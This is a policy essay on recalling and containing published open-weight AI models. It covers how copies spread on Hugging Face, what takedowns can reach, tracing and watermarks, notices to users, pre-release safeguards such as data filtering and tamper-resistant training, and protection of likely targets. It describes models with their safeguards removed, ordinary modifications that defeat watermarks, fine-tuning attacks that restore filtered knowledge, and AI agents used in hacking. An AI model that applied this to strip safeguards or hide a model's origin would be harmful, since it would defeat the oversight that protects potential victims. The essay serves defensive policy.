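In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Many users had used such models to make pornography of people without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before deleting the files, and users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

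The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* expected the ban to remove all 35,000 models it had studied. If the two counts cover the same kind of model, about one in seven reappeared in the archive. The proportion that survived somewhere may be much higher, and people may have saved the most popular models first. Advance notice helps users when a company retires a hosted model, but with harmful weights it mainly gives people time to copy them.

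Hugging Face's removals have been inconsistent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the site took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. It left up other altered models from the same uploader, as well as models that other people advertised for the same purpose. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards may have been made for other reasons. The company did not explain why it removed one model and not the others.

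The same thing has happened with other kinds of content. After a journalist sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual deepfakes, the site removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site removed the Xi models but equivalent models of Joe Biden remained. In a July letter, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face what review it carried out before image-editing tools became public.

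### How copies spread

Deleting the original page does not directly affect existing copies, which can be exact duplicates on other pages (mirrors), file-sharing downloads, private files, compressed versions or derivative models. Deletion can affect adapters, which are small files that contain only changes to a model and need the original weights to work. A new user of an adapter would have to find a mirror of the original.

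Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had more than two million public models by the end of 2025. More than 113,000 were derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the site's records to reconstruct family trees of models. One IBM model had 146 derivatives over five generations, only 18 of them made directly from the original. Most families are broad and shallow, but some reach nearly 40 generations. The real families are larger, because the records include only relationships that uploaders declared.

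Laufer and colleagues also found that documentation tends to get shorter with each generation, and that licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. Someone who uses a distant descendant of a withdrawn model may therefore never learn about the withdrawal.

People can remove the safeguards from published weights. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of them. That is an average of 2.4 copies per model, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. The counts are approximate because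 a language model sorted the pages and nobody checked its accuracy.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does not meaningfully reduce supply. This is plausible for the most copied models, but if a model has no public copies, deleting its page could end public access, at least until somebody uploads a private copy. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so closing those accounts would remove more files than pursuing over a thousand separate producers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. Other people could make replacements, because much of the compression is automated.

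Removal also has to come early to prevent many downloads. Hugging Face says that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Suppose a model has 10,000 downloads in its first week and downloads then halve each week, for a total of about 20,000. Deleting the page after one week prevents at most half of them, and deleting it after four weeks prevents at most about 6%.

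Downloads are also concentrated in a few models. Longpre and colleagues listed every model that was among the 200 most downloaded in any week from June 2020 to August 2025. The 2,875 models on the list made up about 0.15% of those on Hugging Face but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face gives the same percentage for just 200 models, apparently because it misread the study. A site that checked only its few thousand most downloaded models would cover about half of all downloads, but it could easily miss a very dangerous model that is rarely downloaded.

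### What each lever reaches

| Lever | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's page | New users of the official source, and software that fetches the model from there | Every existing copy |
| Hosting sites | Mirrors and derivatives on that site, if staff can recognise them | Other sites, file sharing and private copies |
| Inference providers, which run models for customers | All of a provider's customers at once | People who run the model themselves |
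| Licences | Businesses that want to obey the terms | Anyone willing to break them |
| Copyright notices | Sites that respond to legal complaints | File sharing, and copies that the licence allows |
| Search results | People who do not know where to look | Direct links and renamed copies |

Hosting sites can find exact duplicates automatically, because identical files produce the same checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Compressing a model or training it further changes the checksum, so to find these altered versions, sites have to rely on names, declared relationships to the original model or closer inspection.

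A developer that chose a permissive licence has given up much of its legal power over copies. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight models use, describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was stricter and required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but nothing in the files enforces this.

Copyright takedown notices are most useful against leaks such as LLaMA's, where the developer never gave the public permission to copy the weights. Even then, lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because the numbers are produced by an automatic process. Under US law, an uploader can dispute a notice, and the site can restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

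Removing search results can limit how widely withdrawn weights spread. GitHub told NTIA that most material on the internet is obscure by default and that weights become widely available only when people can discover them. But renamed models are harder to filter. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for the withdrawn name might have missed it.

### Is removal futile once a copy survives?

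Removing published weights does almost nothing to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. Most users are less determined, and 10a Labs found some evidence that convenience matters to them. It identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, which installs a model with a single command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. This growth sped up months before the supply of altered models did, while Ollama was becoming more established.

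If developers choose models that are easy to get, removing a model from the easiest sources could keep it out of many new products even though copies survive. Some of those products might be malicious, because 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as malicious by design, and their makers may also prefer easy installation. However, the timing is weak evidence because interest in all kinds of AI applications was growing in the same period.

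Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were on the same site as the original, so when the original was removed, users could switch to a copy by doing little more than changing an address. A removal will reduce casual use only if the main hosting sites and inference providers also remove the convenient copies.

A removal can also alert businesses and researchers who would stop using a model if they knew about the problem, but they learn very little from a deleted page. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of 52,227 model pages became inaccessible during the study, possibly because their owners had deleted or renamed them. A user who sees an error message cannot tell whether the model was withdrawn for safety reasons or removed in routine tidying. The developer should replace the files with a notice that names the affected versions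 and explains the fault.

A good way to measure the effect of a removal would be to compare total use of the withdrawn model, including its known copies and derivatives, with use of similar models that stayed up. Counting the surviving copies is less informative because it does not show how much people use them. Suppose a model had 1,000 downloads a week before it was withdrawn. Afterward, its copies have 300 a week, while downloads of a similar model have fallen from 1,000 to 800. The removal has then cut downloads by about 500 a week, or 63% of the 800 expected without it.

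Researchers could already study how removal affected the use of Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the download history that Longpre and colleagues published covers the year before its removal and the year after. They would need to separate automatic downloads from real use. They would also miss private copies and some public ones. For example, Hugging Face does not track downloads of M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow. Inference providers could supply better figures by reporting how many requests the model receives. To find out whether new products stopped adopting it, researchers could count how many new applications each month name the model or one of its copies.

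None of these figures would show whether deliberate misuse had fallen. Finding that out would require evidence from investigations of attacks, such as which model the attacker used and whether they obtained it before or after the removal.

Removing a model can also draw attention to it. OctoAI described a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 from Reddit users who assumed the model was toxic. But OctoAI did not measure the surge, and a powerful model only a few hours old would have attracted interest anyway. Civitai's ban is clearer evidence, because the site's users organised their archive in response to the announcement. Reporters seldom write about removals that work, however, so anyone judging from the famous cases would probably overestimate how often copies survive and how much attention removals attract.

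The risk of attracting attention is greatest when a model is already well known and its developer hints at a danger without explaining it. A developer can reduce this risk by privately arranging for the main hosting sites and inference providers to remove the model at the same time, and only then announcing the withdrawal. The announcement should describe the fault precisely enough for users to judge whether it affects them, but leave out details that would help someone exploit it.

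## Tracking and reducing harm from weights that stay in circulation

After a takedown, people can keep using the copies they have, and no company has a complete log of what they do with them. The developer can still gather partial evidence of how the model is used, warn some of the people running it, and help protect its likely victims.

### What developers can see without logs

Download counts are the easiest figures to get, and they help a developer judge how urgent a problem is. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A fall in downloads after a warning suggests that fewer new users are arriving, but download counts don't track what happens to existing copies. Developers can also count derivative models to see where a fault may have spread, as long as uploaders name the original.

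Companies that host the model for customers know much more about how it is used. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that they can monitor use directly and enforce their terms. But nobody knows how many people use these services instead of running the model themselves, so a developer can't work out total use from hosted use. If these companies handle 10 million requests a day, the daily total could be 12 million or 100 million.

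Partnership on AI also wants developers to watch public forums and social media. Public searches have found many altered models, including the banned deepfake models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face. But developers who watch forums will mainly see what people offer or boast about, and will miss careful attackers who post nothing.

Investigations of incidents provide better evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues cite work by the Internet Watch Foundation and others which found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. Investigators can sometimes learn what an attacker asked a model to do. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker gave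 an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

CrowdStrike says attackers have used older open models such as DeepSeek's effectively, though Johnson does not name the model in the Argentine case. Investigations begin after an attack and cover only victims who notice it. Attackers also increasingly write new malicious software for each target, which makes it harder to link attacks to each other.

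A watermark, which is a hidden pattern in a model's text or images, can sometimes link an output to the model that produced it. If the software that runs the model adds the pattern, a user can switch it off. A developer can train some watermarks into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary changes to a model, such as compression, further training and merging, made watermarks undetectable.

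Other methods link a derivative model to its original. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone and developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These methods are less reliable for merged models, models trained on another model's outputs, and models whose origin someone has tried to hide.

Looking for descendants of a few withdrawn models is much easier than comparing every pair of models on Hugging Face, which is impractical. If a site receives 3,000 uploads a day and checks each against 20 withdrawn models, it makes 60,000 comparisons a day. A test that wrongly reports a match in 0.1% of them would produce about 60 false matches, few enough for staff to review.

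The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. The Institute expects the main obstacle to be getting hosting sites to adopt them. Developers have shown little interest so far. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such tracing in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families. Even a perfect match would identify the model but not the person who used it.

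### Warning users and replacing the model

A public safety notice is the quickest response and the only one that can reach people the developer cannot identify. It should describe the fault and give instructions for users. It may also help victims recognise what happened to them.

Direct notice is likely to work better than a press release. In the US consumer recalls discussed earlier, about 6% of consumers acted after a press release and about 50% after direct notice. A developer needs to offer registration when it publishes the weights so that it has contact details for direct notices. Registration could be voluntary and ask only for an email address, since some users have good reasons to stay anonymous.

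These figures allow a rough estimate of how much use the notices would stop. Suppose companies that run the model for customers account for 40% of its use, registered businesses for 20% and anonymous users for 40%. If the first group stops 90% of its use and the others respond like consumers in a recall, with registered businesses stopping 50% and anonymous users 6%, the notices would stop about 48% of total use (36% + 10% + 2.4%). A public notice alone would stop about 6%.

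The real figure could be higher, because replacing a file is easier than returning a heater, or lower, because some anonymous users will want the behaviour that the notice warns about. But in this example three-quarters of the effect comes from the companies that run the model, so the developer should contact them first.

A warning is more useful if the developer also offers a replacement. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a safer version can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner. Users have little reason to switch to a version that is slower or less capable, so the developer should try to include an improvement they want. It should also publish compressed copies of the new version on the same day, since many people cannot run the full model. A business that has fine-tuned the old version will have to repeat that work and may need the developer's help.

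Hosting sites can then make the corrected version the default, so anyone who asks for the model by its general name gets the new files. This reaches people who never read the notice. It doesn't affect copies already downloaded or software that requests the old files by their exact version. A sudden change can also break products, so for a minor fault the site should keep the old files available for a time, with a warning.

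The developer can give businesses that must keep using the old model a separate filter for its inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that anyone can disable such a filter, but considers it useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. A company with customers to protect has a reason to leave it on. A simple filter may also be ready within days, long before a corrected model.

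### Safeguards built in before publication

All these responses depend on cooperation. The EU's Code of Practice recognises that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor and, as Özcan and colleagues explain, encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release. Two approaches are meant to build protection into the weights.

The first approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to restore documents that were probably harmless. This two-step filtering took less than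 1% of the computing power used for training.

On one kind of test of biology knowledge related to such threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after initial training.

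This is a large improvement, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker with more time could go further. The tests also measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make a weapon.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example in a scientific paper. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts how a model processes such material helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried. They point out that a person who can find the paper could read it without a model's help, but a novice might not understand it alone.

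Filtering may work better for some dangers than for others. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is a particularly difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Later work has tried to make filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model can still learn from the rest of a document.

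The second approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make a missing ability hard to restore. The UK AI Security Institute reports that when developers apply it after training, people can undo it within minutes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether suppressing a subject throughout training works better, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

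They then measured how much medical text each model needed to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about a billion weights.

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 tokens |
| The same filtering, with suppression added after training | 150,000 tokens |
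| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Undoing suppression during training took three times as much text as undoing document filtering alone in the smallest models and 20 times as much in the largest, so suppression may become more effective as models grow. But the 2.09 million tokens used in the attack equal only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data. When the researchers continued the attack, suppression lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions. All the methods also made the models worse at biology, a closely related and useful subject. These token counts are not comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and a different measure of success.

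Neither approach can replace a recall. Both require the developer to know before training which abilities will be dangerous, so they don't help with a flaw that nobody expected. The protection in published weights also stays fixed at release, while methods of tampering improve. These safeguards can still raise the effort that misuse requires, which may deter some people from it and give others more time to prepare for it.

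### Protecting the targets

Stopping attacks reduces the harm that attackers can do with a model. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally designed for authorised security tests, direct AI agents through an attack. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

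The NCSC's account, as Johnson reports it, does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so the increase does not measure harm from open weights. The account does suggest that attackers who lost one open model could turn to another or to a reseller.

Defences can work whichever model the attacker uses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though future tools may be stealthier.

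Suppose 10,000 servers have a flaw that an open model can exploit. If the owners repair 9,000 of them, no model can use that flaw against those servers. Deleting 90% of the open model's copies instead could leave every attacker with a copy and all 10,000 servers exposed.

AI can also help defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects a computer only once its owner installs it. Installing fixes in a hurry also has risks, and Johnson reports that widespread patching appears to have contributed to recent outages. Attackers don't have to worry about keeping a hospital's computers running. Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet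 use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Other dangers can be addressed at different points. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. These checks make it harder to turn a model's instructions into a biological weapon, but they work well only if nearly all suppliers do them, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

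A bank can hold an unusual payment and call the customer on a number it already has, which may stop a fraud that began with a cloned voice. Holding payments will also delay some legitimate ones, so the bank has to decide how many delays its customers will accept.

Some harms have no such checkpoint. For example, someone can make a sexual image of a classmate without using a laboratory or a bank. Social media companies can limit how far the image spreads, but by then the classmate may already have suffered serious harm.

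### Using the warning period

If a dangerous ability appears first in a hosted model, defenders have a warning period in which to prepare before an open-weight model with the same ability is released. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. That range is wider than the earlier figure of 6 to 12 months, and both may be out of date.

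The warning period only helps defenders once testers discover the new ability. If open models are nine months behind and testers take one month to discover it, defenders have eight months. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers would still be exposed for four months. It could shorten that time by disconnecting the most vulnerable machines from the internet first.

A recent test may have started such a period. Two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) also told organisations to reassess their risk. If only hosted models can solve the test so far, a delay of 6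 to 12 months would mean open models could solve it between June and December 2027.

Developers can make the period more useful by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their strongest hacking models. They should also tell the people responsible for likely targets as soon as a test reveals a new danger. Defenders get no warning if an open model acquires a dangerous ability first, or if a developer discovers it in a hosted model and keeps the result secret. The period also doesn't help with a flaw found in only one open model.

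### A plan for a flaw found after three months

Suppose a developer publishes a coding model, and three months later a researcher finds that it often writes login pages that let strangers into other people's accounts. Websites already using those login pages will stay vulnerable even if everyone stops using the model.

| Time | Actions | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Reproduce the flaw with the exact published files. Privately alert the companies that run the model and the main hosting sites. Give them a simple filter that blocks requests for login pages | Share of requests at those companies that pass through the filter |
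| Week 1 | Publish a notice and contact registered downloaders. Ask hosting sites to add a warning and make an unaffected older model the default. Release a scanner that finds the faulty code | Share of registered businesses that confirm they have acted |
| Month 3 | Have a corrected version and compressed copies available. Look for derivative models that still have the flaw and contact their makers | Share of new downloads and hosted requests that use the corrected version; share of faulty login pages that owners have repaired |

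Each measure should lead to a decision. If the filter covers only 60% of requests after the first day, the developer should call the remaining companies. If few businesses reply in the first week, the developer could ask the hosting site or a trade association to send a second notice, since car owners responded better to letters from state agencies than to letters from manufacturers alone.

The share of repaired login pages is the most important figure because it measures the danger directly. Researchers could scan a random sample of websites whose owners agree to take part. If they found 50 faulty pages per 1,000 sites in the first week and 15 at month 3, the danger would have fallen by 70%, even if nobody knew how many copies of the model remained. The scan would also find faulty pages written by derivative models the developer did not know about.

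The plan would be different if the model were unexpectedly good at breaking into a particular hospital records system. People who wanted that ability would ignore a corrected version of the model, so the developer should contact the maker of the records system on day 1. The developer would then mainly track the share of hospitals that had installed a fix. It should delay the public notice until the fix was available, unless attackers were already using the flaw.

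### The burden on small developers

Plans like this take staff and money. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring is expensive and that safety measures for particular uses can require substantial resources, especially for smaller organisations. A student who publishes a model, for example, cannot answer calls from hospitals at night. If the law required such support, many small developers might stop publishing models, leaving large companies with less competition.

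The duties can instead depend on how widely people use a model and how dangerous it could be. Because downloads from Hugging Face are concentrated in a few thousand models, a threshold based on downloads would exempt nearly everyone who publishes there. A second threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities would cover a powerful model with few users. Most small developers could be required only to keep a working contact address, post a warning when they learn of a serious fault, and let the hosting site act if they don't respond.

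Hosting sites could do much of the remaining work for everyone by providing a shared system for notices, a reporting form and a service that traces derivative models. They already have the user accounts and download records, and some earn money from running the models.

Filtering the training data is also affordable for a developer that can pay to train a model from scratch. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 an hour for each processor. A developer that only fine-tunes someone else's model cannot remove what that model has already learned, so whoever trained the original should have the duty to filter.
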